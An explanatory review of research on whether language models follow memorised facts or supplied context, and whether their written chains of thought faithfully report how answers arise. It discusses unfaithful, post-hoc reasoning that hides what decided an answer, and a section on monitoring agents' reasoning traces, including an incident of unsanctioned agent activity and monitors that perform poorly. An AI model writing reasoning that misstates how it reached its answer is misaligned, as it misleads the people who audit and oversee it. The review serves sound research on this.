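# Whether language models' written reasoning is faithful when memorised facts compete with the given context

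## Three sources of an answer, and what faithful reasoning means

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each one from all the text so far. Developers train it on very large collections of writing. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the network turns input into output, and stores in them much of what those writings contain about the world. A model can therefore answer that Paris is in France without being given a document. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) calls this stored information parametric knowledge; the everyday word is "memory".

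A model's memory has gaps and goes out of date, so developers often supply text, called the context, along with the question. In retrieval-augmented generation, for instance, a program searches a collection of documents and places the closest matches in the prompt. The context can also be a list of rules or a single premise that the user wants the model to reason from. A knowledge conflict arises when context and memory support different answers. Which one the model should follow depends on the case. For example, it should follow a recent document when its memory is out of date, but not a forged document when its memory is correct. Augenstein considers the question of when context should override memory underexplored.

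Sometimes the question itself determines which facts the model should use. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, build their experiments on this example: "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" The right answer is Italy, and reaching it takes both the premise and stored knowledge. The model has to recall that the tower is in Paris, which is not in the premise, and set aside the stored fact that Paris is in France. Yamin and colleagues call the first task selective retrieval and the second contextual override. A model can fail by falling back on its stored facts (context-ignoring) or by following the prompt blindly (context-overfitting).

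### The written chain

Since 2022 researchers have known that models often do better on hard questions when they write out intermediate steps before answering. Telling a model to think step by step is often enough to make it do this. The steps are called the chain of thought, or the chain. For the Paris question, the chain might read, "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The question places Paris in Italy. So the tower would stand in Italy." The model predicts each step from the text so far, including the earlier steps, so the chain can hold intermediate results. Writing a chain also gives the network more computation to work with, whatever the words are, as *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) points out. A chain can therefore improve an answer without describing how the model reached it.

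Reasoning models, which became widely available after OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, write a long chain of reasoning without being asked to. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, often with a reward that depends only on whether the final answer is right. Such a reward favours chains that lead to right answers, whether or not they correctly describe how the model got there. The reasoning trace usually appears in a separate thinking section, which users may never see in full. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish the raw trace from the provider's summary of it, and both from the explanation shown in the interface. A summary can drop hedges and self-corrections, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was, so a finding about raw traces may not apply to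 what a customer reads.

People read chains of thought to check answers, audit decisions and monitor systems, and these uses have different requirements. Someone checking the perimeter of a triangle needs only a valid derivation, which establishes the result however the model reached it. An auditor who wants to know why a system recommended one treatment over another needs the system's real reasons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give the case of a self-driving car that registers a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while its chain reads "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who believed the chain would debug the wrong fault. From a sample of 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought, they estimated that 21.7% rest a central claim on the chain reflecting the model's computation. The share was 40% among medical papers (14 of 35) and 38% among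 papers on autonomous systems (14 of 37). These figures are rough because a language model classified the papers and the subgroups are small, but the assumption is clearly common.

Of the uses of written reasoning, AI developers care most about monitoring. Automated monitors read AI agents' reasoning traces for signs of misconduct, and OpenAI describes preserving this ability as a core goal of its research programme. Davies and Bearman (2026) report in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI said its monitor, had it been running, would probably have caught the unsanctioned agent activity in an incident involving the company Hugging Face. They add that OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and that Google DeepMind called its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models.

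A monitor can fail even when it has all the relevant information. Li and colleagues gave a panel of three language models the code, the trace, the answer and the reference answer for a set of security tasks. For one of the models under review, the panel matched the human verdict in 42% of cases, while always giving the most common verdict would have matched it in 53%. Whether a chain of thought reflects the model's computation is a separate question from whether a monitor can use it, and most of the evidence on memory and context concerns the first question.

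### How memory, context and chain combine

Call the question Q, the context X, the chain C and the answer A. A model with weights θ samples the chain first and the answer second:

C ~ p_θ(C | Q, X), then A ~ p_θ(A | Q, X, C)

The weights θ, which store memorised facts, appear in both expressions. The context X does too, because the model still has access to the original text when it writes the answer. The model can therefore compute its answer from the weights and the context without using the written steps C.

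*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the same contrast as two routes, one from prompt to chain to answer and one straight from prompt to answer. For knowledge conflicts, it helps to split the direct route according to whether the answer comes from the context or from memory. A model that answers "Italy" without using its chain may have used the premise directly. If it answers "France", it has more likely used the stored fact about Paris. The chain also mixes context and memory. In the Paris example, the step about the tower's location comes from memory and the step about Italy comes from the context. An answer can draw on the context, memory and the chain in any proportion, and the proportions can vary between questions.

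### Faithful, plausible, correct and context-following

A chain of reasoning is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the answer, whether or not the answer is right. The idea predates chain-of-thought prompting. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) defined faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguished it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may act on reasons that played no part in the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this might be the worst case.

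Two rules for testing follow from Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness. Human ratings of an explanation's quality cannot establish that it is faithful, because they measure how plausible it is. Checking the model's answers against an answer key cannot establish this either, since an explanation can accurately describe how the model reached a wrong answer. They also wanted researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, arguing that every explanation simplifies and will fail on some input.

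Barez and colleagues break faithfulness into parts. The steps must be causally relevant, so a step fails if replacing it with its negation would leave the answer unchanged. The answer must depend on the reasoning and not on some other factor that the chain leaves out. The chain must also be complete, meaning that it names the causes that mattered, though it need not list every internal computation. A chain for the Paris question can omit how the network recognised the words "Eiffel Tower", but if a stored fact decided the answer, the chain must mention it.

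Soundness, meaning correct logic, may not belong on the list. Barez and colleagues write that it is not a strict requirement, since a model can itself reason badly, but a few lines later they call all their criteria jointly necessary. In an earlier version of the paper, they required a faithful chain to be procedurally correct. The looser reading is better because the strict one would count an accurate record of a mistake as unfaithful, and a reader trying to find where a model went wrong would have to discard the chains that show it.

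Some evidence suggests that faithfulness and correctness are distinct in practice as well as in definition. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) compares a measure of unfaithfulness with the correctness of answers and finds no consistently clear association across datasets and models. It does find that answers with higher unfaithfulness scores tended to have higher model uncertainty. Such results depend on the measure used. Researchers cannot observe the decision process directly, so they rely on proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the results of these proxies can vary across tasks and models.

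Context-following means giving the answer that the context supports, which is also different from being correct. If a document contains an error, a model that follows it will be wrong. It is harder to notice when a model answers correctly without using the context. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a benchmark of geographic questions, starts from the criticism that ordinary scoring cannot distinguish a model that uses the supplied brief from one that ignores it and happens to be right.

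Researchers who work on document question answering also use "faithfulness" to mean following the given context. *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (2023) uses the word this way, as does *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which contrasts "faithful" responses with "stubborn" ones. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) defines it more strictly. A faithful model must answer only from the supplied text and abstain when the text is insufficient, and a correct answer recalled from memory counts as "leakage". None of these definitions concerns the model's written reasoning. A model that recalled the answer and wrote that it had done so would be faithful by Jacovi and Goldberg's definition but unfaithful by Zhang and colleagues'.

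A second pair of terms, used by Tutek and colleagues, adds to the confusion. They call faithfulness "contextual" when it is measured by altering text, for example by deleting a step from the chain and seeing whether the answer changes. They call it "parametric" when it is measured by altering the weights, which they do by making a model unlearn the content of a step. Both terms concern the chain, not whether the model followed a document.

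The Paris question shows why they wanted the second kind of test, which alters the weights. If the sentence "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" is deleted from the chain, the model may well still answer "Italy", because it can restore the missing fact from memory. The deletion test would then show that the sentence had no effect, although the fact in it was essential. Altering the weights targets the stored fact itself, but it can't test the step that puts Paris in Italy, because that claim came from the prompt and isn't stored in the weights. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that a test on the weights covers only knowledge that the chain states, and that the two kinds of test can reach different conclusions about the same chain.

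### Four answers to the Paris question

The table uses these terms to sort what a model might do with the Paris question. The column on what produced the answer is assumed for the example. In real cases, nobody can tell this from the text alone.

| Outcome | What produced the answer | Written chain | Answer | Right under the premise? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise used, openly | The premise, plus the stored fact that the tower is in Paris | The tower is in Paris. The question puts Paris in Italy. So it stands in Italy. | Italy | Yes | Yes |
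| Premise ignored, openly | The stored fact that Paris is in France | Paris is really in France, so I disregard the premise. | France | No | Yes |
| Premise ignored, covertly | The stored fact that Paris is in France | I take Paris to be in Italy. On that basis the tower stands in France. | France | No | No |
| Wrong steps, right answer | The premise, plus the stored fact that the tower is in Paris | The tower is in Rome. Rome is in Italy. So it stands in Italy. | Italy | Yes | No |

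The model that openly ignores the premise makes an error, because the user asked it to reason from that premise. Its written reasoning still accurately shows where the answer "France" came from, so a reader can see the problem at once and rephrase the question.

A model that covertly ignores the premise makes an error and reasons unfaithfully. The contradiction is visible in the crude example in the table, but a more polished chain would hide it. Suppose the model had written that the premise moves only the city, while the tower, as a French national monument, would remain on French soil. The same words could be faithful or unfaithful, depending on how the model reached its answer. If this argument led it to "France", the chain is faithful and the dispute is about how to read the question. If the stored fact had already settled the answer, the argument is post-hoc reasoning, a justification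 the model composed for a conclusion it already had.

When wrong steps accompany a right answer, a grader who checks only the answer will miss them. Barez and colleagues describe a similar case in arithmetic, where a chain gives a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 and a later step uses the correct value, 13, without mentioning the change. They call this silent error correction. If, contrary to the stipulation, the model had actually relied on the false belief that the tower is in Rome, the same chain would be a faithful record of bad reasoning that happened to reach the right answer.

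Preferring memory to the context is therefore unfaithful only when the chain gives a different account of what happened. The answers alone cannot show this, because in the four outcomes "Italy" and "France" each appear once with a faithful chain and once with an unfaithful one. A model that always answered "France", and always wrote that it was disregarding the premise, would fail every item on a test of context-following, but all its chains would accurately describe how it reached its answers.

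## Question-answering tests: when models follow memory and when they follow the document

Counting answers cannot settle whether a chain is faithful, but it does show how often memory wins when it disagrees with a document. The usual test has three steps. Researchers ask a model a question without any document, to confirm that it knows the answer. They ask again with a passage that supports a different answer, and then record which of the two answers the model gives. Many report the result as a memorisation ratio:

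M = o / (o + s)

Here o is the share of replies that give the original, memorised answer, and s is the share that give the passage's answer. The ratio ranges from 0, when no reply gives the memorised answer, to 1, when none gives the passage's answer. It excludes refusals and other wrong answers, so it can be low even when the model did not usually follow the passage.

A model can look more responsive to context than it is if researchers don't check whether it knows the answer without a document. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the fact. When the fact was a book's author, the smaller models almost never gave the memorised answer. But without the false statement, GPT-2 and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the authors at all, so they had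 no memorised answer to give.

### Substituted names and fluent passages

The early tests relied on entity substitution, in which software finds the name that answers a question and replaces it throughout the passage with another name of the same type. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about whom the United States fought in the First World War. The original passage says that the country declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917. After the software replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan", the model still answered "Germany".

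That model was a version of T5, an early text-generating network, that Longpre and colleagues had trained on a question set called Natural Questions. It gave the substituted name in little more than half of cases at best. It gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and otherwise gave something else, often an answer that wasn't in the passage. A version trained on news questions gave the original answer in up to 75% of cases.

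Models followed memory over the passage mostly on familiar questions, those whose answers also occurred in the training questions. The memorisation ratio was 27.1% on these and 1.5% on the rest. On familiar questions, it rose from under 15% in the smallest model to at least 50% in the largest, which had 11 billion weights. Training with poorly matched passages also raised the ratio, presumably because the model learned that the passage was often useless. Longpre and colleagues kept every question the model answered correctly with the original passage in view, but did not check whether it could answer without the passage, so the 1.5% may partly reflect questions whose answers it had not memorised.

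Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that substitution produced passages too easy to dismiss. Swapping one name in a text about the American capital yields "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", where everything except the swapped name still points to Washington. They therefore asked ChatGPT to write contrary passages from scratch, such as one explaining that Jeff Dean, not Demis Hassabis, was chief scientist of Google DeepMind. To check the memories more strictly, they had each of eight models answer without a document and write a passage supporting its answer, then discarded any question on which the model changed its answer after reading its own passage.

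When names in the document were substituted, the models often kept their memorised answers, and ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 did so most often. The same models mostly switched to the document's answer when given fluent passages, so the difference must come from the passages. Fluency may not be the only cause, because a passage written from scratch also argues for its answer and adds supporting detail.

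Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, sums up the contrast as about 47% memorised answers in the tests by Longpre and colleagues against 96% context-following in those by Xie and colleagues. Neither figure summarises the original paper well. Longpre and colleagues report no overall figure of 47%, and their ratios vary widely with model size and question familiarity. The 96% matches only ChatGPT's result on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works. ChatGPT's memorisation ratio there was 3.7% after it read two passages that contradicted its memorised answer and none that supported it. Across the eight models, the ratio on PopQA ranged from 1.7% to 15.8%. On StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that require several facts, it reached 44.9% for the small model Vicuna-7B.

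The gap between the two kinds of passage persists in a newer model but is much smaller. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B rated the passage's answer more probable than the memorised one in 88% of substitution items and 98% of fluent ones. Because the test compared only those two answers, it excluded the stray answers that made up much of the 2021 results.

### When other evidence supports memory

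When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 passages that supported its memory alongside contrary ones, it followed memory much more often. Its memorisation ratio on PopQA was 8.9% with two contrary passages alone, 50.3% with one supporting passage and two contrary ones, 65.4% with one of each, and 75.4% with two of each. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The term is a little harsh, because a reader who knows something about the subject has good reason to prefer whichever of two conflicting documents fits that knowledge, unless the knowledge is out of date.

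Tests with many passages fit this pattern. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found 2–15% memorisation when researchers altered every passage. When some passages still supported the original answer, models leaned towards it.

The order of the passages also matters, although studies disagree on which position models favour. In Xie and colleagues' tests, Llama2-7B tended to follow the last passage. Its memorisation ratio was 33.3% when the passage supporting its memory came first and 82.8% when the contrary passage came first. ChatGPT slightly favoured the first passage, and order hardly affected GPT-4. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, tested seven models on passages that contradict one another and found a consistent preference for the earlier evidence.

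### Well-known facts

Jeripity Venkata argues that much of the disagreement in this literature comes from comparing unlike situations, and sorts them into three "regimes". When a model sees one document and nothing else, the quality of the document matters most. When the model's own answer is also an option, the result depends on how firmly the model learned the fact in training. When the instructions say which source to use, they matter more than either the document's quality or the strength of the model's memory.

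Jeripity Venkata asked five models 450 PopQA questions. In the single-document condition, one false sentence preceded the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. In another condition, the model first answered the question, and the next message presented the same sentence as coming from a new source that disagreed. Claude's rate fell to 85.1%, GPT-5.5's to 84.0% and DeepSeek V3's to 53.4%. Because the message announced the disagreement, the earlier answer may not be the only cause of the drop.

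After the model had given its own answer, well-known facts resisted the document more. Jeripity Venkata measured popularity by the monthly Wikipedia views of the question's subject and fitted a logistic regression for each model:

log-odds of following the document = α + β · log(page views + 1)

The odds are the chance of following the document divided by the chance of keeping the memorised answer. Each extra unit of log page views multiplies these odds by e^β, and β ranged from −0.38 to −0.50, so each unit cuts the odds by 31–40%. If the logarithm is natural, one unit means about 2.7 times as many page views. At Claude's β of −0.39, a model that follows the document 95% of the time on an obscure subject would follow it about 76% of the time on a subject with a hundred times as many views. Claude's observed rates were 95.3% for the least popular third of the questions and 71.7% for the most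 popular.

Even for famous subjects, then, most models usually followed the document. Popularity barely affected Gemini 2.5 Flash, which followed the document 96.0% of the time for the least popular subjects and 94.5% for the most popular, and its coefficient is the least certain. In the single-document condition, only Llama 4 Maverick showed a marked effect of popularity. It is also unclear what popularity is a proxy for. The models answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly without a document, and the regression did not control for whether a model had the fact right, so part of the effect may reflect whether the models knew a fact or had guessed it.

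Popularity, too, predicts reliance on memory in only some models. Fouilhé and colleagues found that 17 of their 31 models relied on memory more for frequently mentioned countries, while Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B did not. One explanation they offer is that a model trained on enough text stores even rare facts firmly. Augenstein reports that whether a fact changes over time predicted resistance to the document better than popularity did. Models readily followed the document on facts that never change but relied on memory for facts that change often, which is awkward because those are the facts retrieval is supposed to update. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect using the number of edits to each subject's Wikidata entry, but those questions mostly concern stable facts, such as who directed a film.

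### The same facts under different tasks

Most of these experiments treat the document's answer as the right one, or count how often the model follows each source. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) kept the facts fixed and varied the task. They first identified each model's belief by asking the same question in several wordings and keeping only consistent answers. They then prepared one passage that agreed with the belief, one that contradicted it plausibly and one that contradicted it implausibly. For example, if a model believes that debris from an asteroid impact carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction attributes the grooves to Mars's gravity and an implausible one attributes them to a dance party. They used these passages in five tasks.

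| Task | What the model should do | Effect of the contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Copy the answering sentence from the passage | Little |
| Context only | Answer from the passage and ignore memory | Accuracy falls, in GPT-5.2 by about 31 points when the passage is implausible |
| Memory only | Answer from memory and ignore the passage | GPT-5.2 falls from 89.2% to 33.7% when the passage is plausible, and to 71.8% when it is implausible |
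| Memory and context | Give both the memorised answer and the passage's | Scores fall |
| Two passages | Report both answers from two passages that disagree | All six models score higher when the contradicting passage is implausible |

Memory interfered with GPT-5.2's answers when it was told to use only the passage, and the passage interfered when it was told to use only memory. Plausible passages did far more harm than implausible ones on the memory-only task, but they did not reliably help on the context-only task. Someone who ran only the context-only task would conclude that GPT-5.2 relies too much on memory, while the memory-only task alone would suggest that it relies too much on the passage.

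Jeripity Venkata also varied the instructions. When told to use only the document, all five models followed it essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed the document 6.1% of the time and DeepSeek V3 70.8%. The context-only task in Sun and colleagues' study was harder, probably because it used longer passages and sometimes absurd claims, whereas Jeripity Venkata's documents were single false sentences with a plain answer to repeat.

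Sun and colleagues next tested whether explanations make a passage more persuasive. They added a rationale to the plausible contradictions, explaining why the passage disagreed with the model's belief. This raised accuracy on context-only questions and lowered it on memory-only ones, because the extra text in favour of the passage's answer helps when the model should use the passage and distracts it otherwise. Some of the benefit seems to come from the amount of text rather than the argument, since repeating the original passage to the same length raised context-only accuracy as much or more, with less harm to memory-only answers. The rationales were supplied to the models, not written by them. On every task except extraction, the models had to write an explanation before choosing an answer, so the comparison cannot show whether asking a model for its reasons makes it rely more on context.

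The same weakness can distort the scoring of these tests, because researchers often use a language model as the grader. On a sample of 50 answers, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with human graders less (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement) than the humans agreed with each other (0.90). In one case, the question was whether a toothache can be treated at home, the reference answer was yes, and the passage recommended motor oil. The tested model repeated the passage, including its claim that home treatment works. GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous, although its job was only to compare the answer with the reference.

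### Do models favour memory?

When given one fluent, plausible document and no instruction to distrust it, current models usually give the document's answer, even when it contradicts what they memorised. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions that all five repeatedly answered correctly on their own. After reading a document that contradicted their answer, the models adopted the document's answer in most cases on every set of questions except FaithEval, whose documents make openly false claims. Of the five models, GPT-5.4 and Claude kept their memorised answers most often. These adoption rates do not measure whether the models told the user about the disagreement.

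The preference reverses, or at least weakens, when the contradiction is crude or absurd, when other text in the prompt supports the memorised answer, when the model has already committed to a well-known fact, or when the instructions favour the model's own knowledge. Small changes of wording can also affect whether the model follows its memory or the prompt. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, expressed 3,462 false claims in 19 ways and tested them on 18 models. Commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France") and appeals to authority persuaded the models more than reports of someone else's belief ("My brother believes the capital of France is London"). This difference is sensible, since a brother's belief is weak evidence. Talking to the model as if to a child was also among the most persuasive styles, which is harder to justify.

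The phrasing of a question can change how often a model gives the memorised answer, even when the false claim stays the same. Fouilhé and colleagues compared a plain question about a country's capital with an unfinished sentence that began "Of course, the capital of…". In Qwen3-14B, the share of memorised answers differed by as much as 95 percentage points between the two. A percentage measured with one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves in general.

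Larger models tend to favour memory more, according to Du and colleagues and Fouilhé and colleagues, but part of the reason is that they know more. *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* tested GPT-3-era models and found that larger ones gave more memorised answers across all questions. On the questions that each model could answer unaided, however, larger models were generally better at switching to the passage's answer. Further training after the initial stage has no consistent effect. Du and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models followed context less than their base models. Fouilhé and colleagues found that further training made Ministral-3 Instruct rely more on memory and Qwen3 rely on it less.

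None of these rates applies directly to everyday use. Augenstein reports that real retrieved documents seldom conflict with what the model has memorised, and that synthetic tests overestimate how often models reject the context.

### Prompts that favour the document, and prompts that favour memory

Early remedies tried to make models follow the passage. *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* turned the passage into a statement by a narrator ("Bob said…") and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion". In one passage, the name of the 2017 Super Bowl halftime headliner was replaced with "Bosco". GPT-3.5 answered "Lady Gaga" to the ordinary question and "Bosco" when asked for Bob's opinion. Across Natural Questions, the rewording lowered the memorisation ratio from 35.2% to 11.0%. Adding worked examples whose passages contained false facts, along with an instruction to read the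 passage, lowered it to 3.0%. Worked examples with true passages raised the ratio to 53.3% under the ordinary prompt, perhaps because they could be answered without reading.

The rewording works partly by changing the task. Lady Gaga performed at that show, but Bob said that Bosco did, and a model can report Bob's view without accepting it. The method also assumes that the passage is reliable. Augenstein's group later compared techniques ranging from prompts to changes inside the network and found that none was clearly best in every case.

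When the document is false, following memory is the right response. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) scored answers against the facts rather than the passage. They wrote a true, a false and an uninformative passage for each of 3,629 questions about news events. Their ordinary prompt warned that the passage might be wrong and told the model to give the answer it believed. On events from before the models' training cutoffs, o4-mini still adopted the false answer 33.9% of the time and GPT-5.1 42.7%, while the other three models did so about 80% of the time.

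Lai and Huang then asked the models to check that the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, and to use it as the main basis for the answer. Adoption of false answers rose to 87.0% in o4-mini and 74.8% in GPT-5.1. Accuracy with true passages also fell. In GPT-5.1 it dropped from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because the model declined to answer. A false passage can still be relevant, detailed and self-consistent, so checking for those qualities will not expose it. A further comparison on recent events suggests that the models did worse because they were told to prioritise the passage, not because they were asked to check it. Prioritising the passage without a check raised adoption in all five models tested, and adoption was lower with the prompt that included the check.

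A prompt that warned models about misleading passages and told them to prioritise their own knowledge recovered 82.5–98.9% of the correct answers lost under the checking prompt, depending on the model. Accuracy with true passages stayed within one percentage point of its level under the ordinary prompt. The warning helped much less with questions about events after the training cutoff, where the models had little stored knowledge. On these questions, o4-mini adopted the false answer 75.2% of the time, compared with 82.3% under the ordinary prompt.

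## Reasoning from premises that contradict known facts

In most question-answering tests, a model can follow the document by copying a name from it. Reasoning from a false premise usually requires more than copying, because the model must override one stored fact, work out which other stored facts this affects, and still use the rest.

A model can answer even the Paris question by copying "Italy", the only country it mentions. Two variations from Yamin and colleagues prevent this. In the first, the question is which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if New York were in Canada. The answer is still France, so a model that copies from the premise will wrongly answer "Canada". In the second, the question is what language people would speak in Paris if it were in Spain. The expected answer, Spanish, isn't in the question.

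### Four kinds of premise

Yamin and colleagues tested larger models on cause and effect. In each prompt, they told the model to assume that one event causes another and then asked a yes-or-no question about causes, so guessing would score 50%. They compared GPT-4o answering directly, GPT-4o writing a chain of thought first, GPT-5 in thinking mode, and a version of GPT-4o they fine-tuned (trained further) on 160 counterfactual examples with written reasoning.

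| Premise | Example | Accuracy without fine-tuning | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforces memory | Excessive rain causes flooding. Does it cause infrastructure damage? | 90% or more | 90% or more |
| Adds to memory | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60–75% | About 90% |
| Contradicts memory | Excessive rain causes desert expansion. Does it promote cactus growth? | Near 50% | Slightly higher |
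| Irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | High, and almost perfect for GPT-5 | Higher than GPT-4o without fine-tuning |

Models still did poorly when the premise contradicted memory, even when they wrote out a chain of thought, and GPT-5's longer reasoning didn't fix this. Yamin and colleagues conclude that models often fall back on stored facts alone, but a score near 50% doesn't quite fit that conclusion. Where memory and premise support opposite answers, a model that always followed memory would score close to zero. The models seem to have switched between the two, and Yamin and colleagues also describe the answers as oscillating.

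### Does the desert question have one right answer?

The answer key for the cactus question is presumably "yes", because under the premise rain expands deserts, and deserts suit cacti. But the premise adds a cause without removing any others. Heavy rain could still rot a cactus's roots, and a larger desert gives cacti more room without making any of them grow. A model could therefore accept the premise in full and still answer "no".

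The prompt asks whether one event "logically" causes another, although causation isn't a logical relation, and the direct version also invites the model to extrapolate beyond the context. A language model generated the chains of events, including "anticausal" ones such as obesity leading to weight loss, and Yamin and colleagues report no human check of the resulting questions. Some answers counted as errors in this condition may therefore be reasonable readings of an unclear question. The drop from the reinforcing condition is still large, but it is weaker evidence about memory than it appears.

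Many counterfactual questions have no single answer, so Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) graded the explanations instead in *The Illusion of What If*. For example, a sensible response to what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on could discuss slower mobile internet or other portable devices. They gave 220 such questions to six models. GPT-5.4 graded each response on whether its text supported the causal links it drew and whether it met the question's list of requirements, including staying with the premise. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1.

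Among responses that scored below 60, 14.5% of GPT-5.5's drifted from the premise, compared with 30.3% of Claude's and 35.5–38.8% of those from the other four models. Missing or unsupported causal links were more common in every model, at 49.3–70.3%. Recent models still sometimes drift from a premise in long answers, but their weak answers more often fail to explain how one event leads to the next. These percentages cover only weak answers, so they do not show how often a model drifts overall.

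### Small models trained from scratch

Commercial models go through training that rewards factual accuracy, which might discourage them from accepting false premises. To remove that factor, Yamin and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on an invented world. It consisted of a graph of entities joined by relations, with one token for each entity and relation. A stored fact had the form (entity, relation, entity). A two-step question named a starting entity and two relations, and the model had to find the entity at the end:

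e₁ –r₁→ e₂ –r₂→ e₃

In the Eiffel Tower example, e₁ is the tower, e₂ is Paris and e₃ is France. Training continued until the models could combine stored facts to answer two-step questions they had not seen. Unlike the desert question, each of these has one right answer by construction.

Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on questions that began with a false premise. The premise changed the first link in a third of the questions, the second link in another third, and an unrelated link in the rest. A change to the second link is harder to handle because the model must recall e₂ before it can tell that the premise matters. Placing Paris in Italy is one such change, since the tower does not appear in the premise.

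Early in fine-tuning, the models learned to repeat the entity at the end of the premise. This gave high accuracy when the premise changed the second link, because that entity is then always the right answer. Although they learned to use premises, the models did not learn to recognise when one was irrelevant. They never did well with irrelevant premises, even though these made up a third of the training examples.

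Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write out both steps of ordinary factual questions, and it reached 100% accuracy, so fine-tuning itself was not the obstacle. Timing also made a large difference. Mixing counterfactual questions into the original training brought accuracy close to 100% even on the worst of the three kinds, and marking those questions with a special token sped this up.

The small models relied too much on the premise, while the commercial models seemed to rely on it too little. Yamin and colleagues attribute this to the commercial models' training in factual accuracy. Their explanation is plausible but untested, and the two experiments also differ in their tasks and in how clear their questions are.

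### Belief bias in logical arguments

Formal logic gives clearer answers than causation because whether a conclusion follows does not depend on whether it is true. People find it hard to separate validity from truth. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) cites 1983 work by the psychologists Evans, Barston and Pollard on belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is, and finds the same bias in most of the models it tests. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which models tended to call arguments valid if their content was believable and invalid if it clashed with common sense, whatever their form.

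Four short arguments show how the bias works.

| Argument | Valid? | Conclusion believable? | Error that belief bias produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| All siameses are cats. All cats are felines. So all siameses are felines. | Yes | Yes | None |
| All felines are cats. All cats are siameses. So all felines are siameses. | Yes | No | Rejecting a valid argument |
| All siameses are felines. All cats are felines. So all siameses are cats. | No | Yes | Accepting an invalid argument |
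| All siameses are felines. All cats are felines. So all cats are siameses. | No | No | None |

The argument that all felines are siameses is valid, although its conclusion is false. Its premises are that all felines are cats and that all cats are siameses. If both were true, any feline, such as a lion, would be a cat and therefore a siamese. The argument that all siameses are cats has a true conclusion but is invalid. Replacing "cats" with "lions" keeps both premises true but changes the conclusion to "all siameses are lions", which is false.

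*Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called CounterLogic. It has 1,800 problems, 200 for each of nine logical forms: modus ponens, modus tollens, hypothetical syllogism, disjunctive syllogism, three kinds of dilemma, commutation and material implication. Half the arguments in each form are valid, and half are believable. The two properties are balanced against each other, so a model cannot score well by judging plausibility. GPT-4o rewrote the problems in everyday language to make the forms harder to recognise.

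Joishy and colleagues ran 11 models on CounterLogic and five existing datasets. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering and were instructed to ignore whether the premises were true. On valid arguments, average accuracy was 72% when the conclusion was believable and 58% when it was not.

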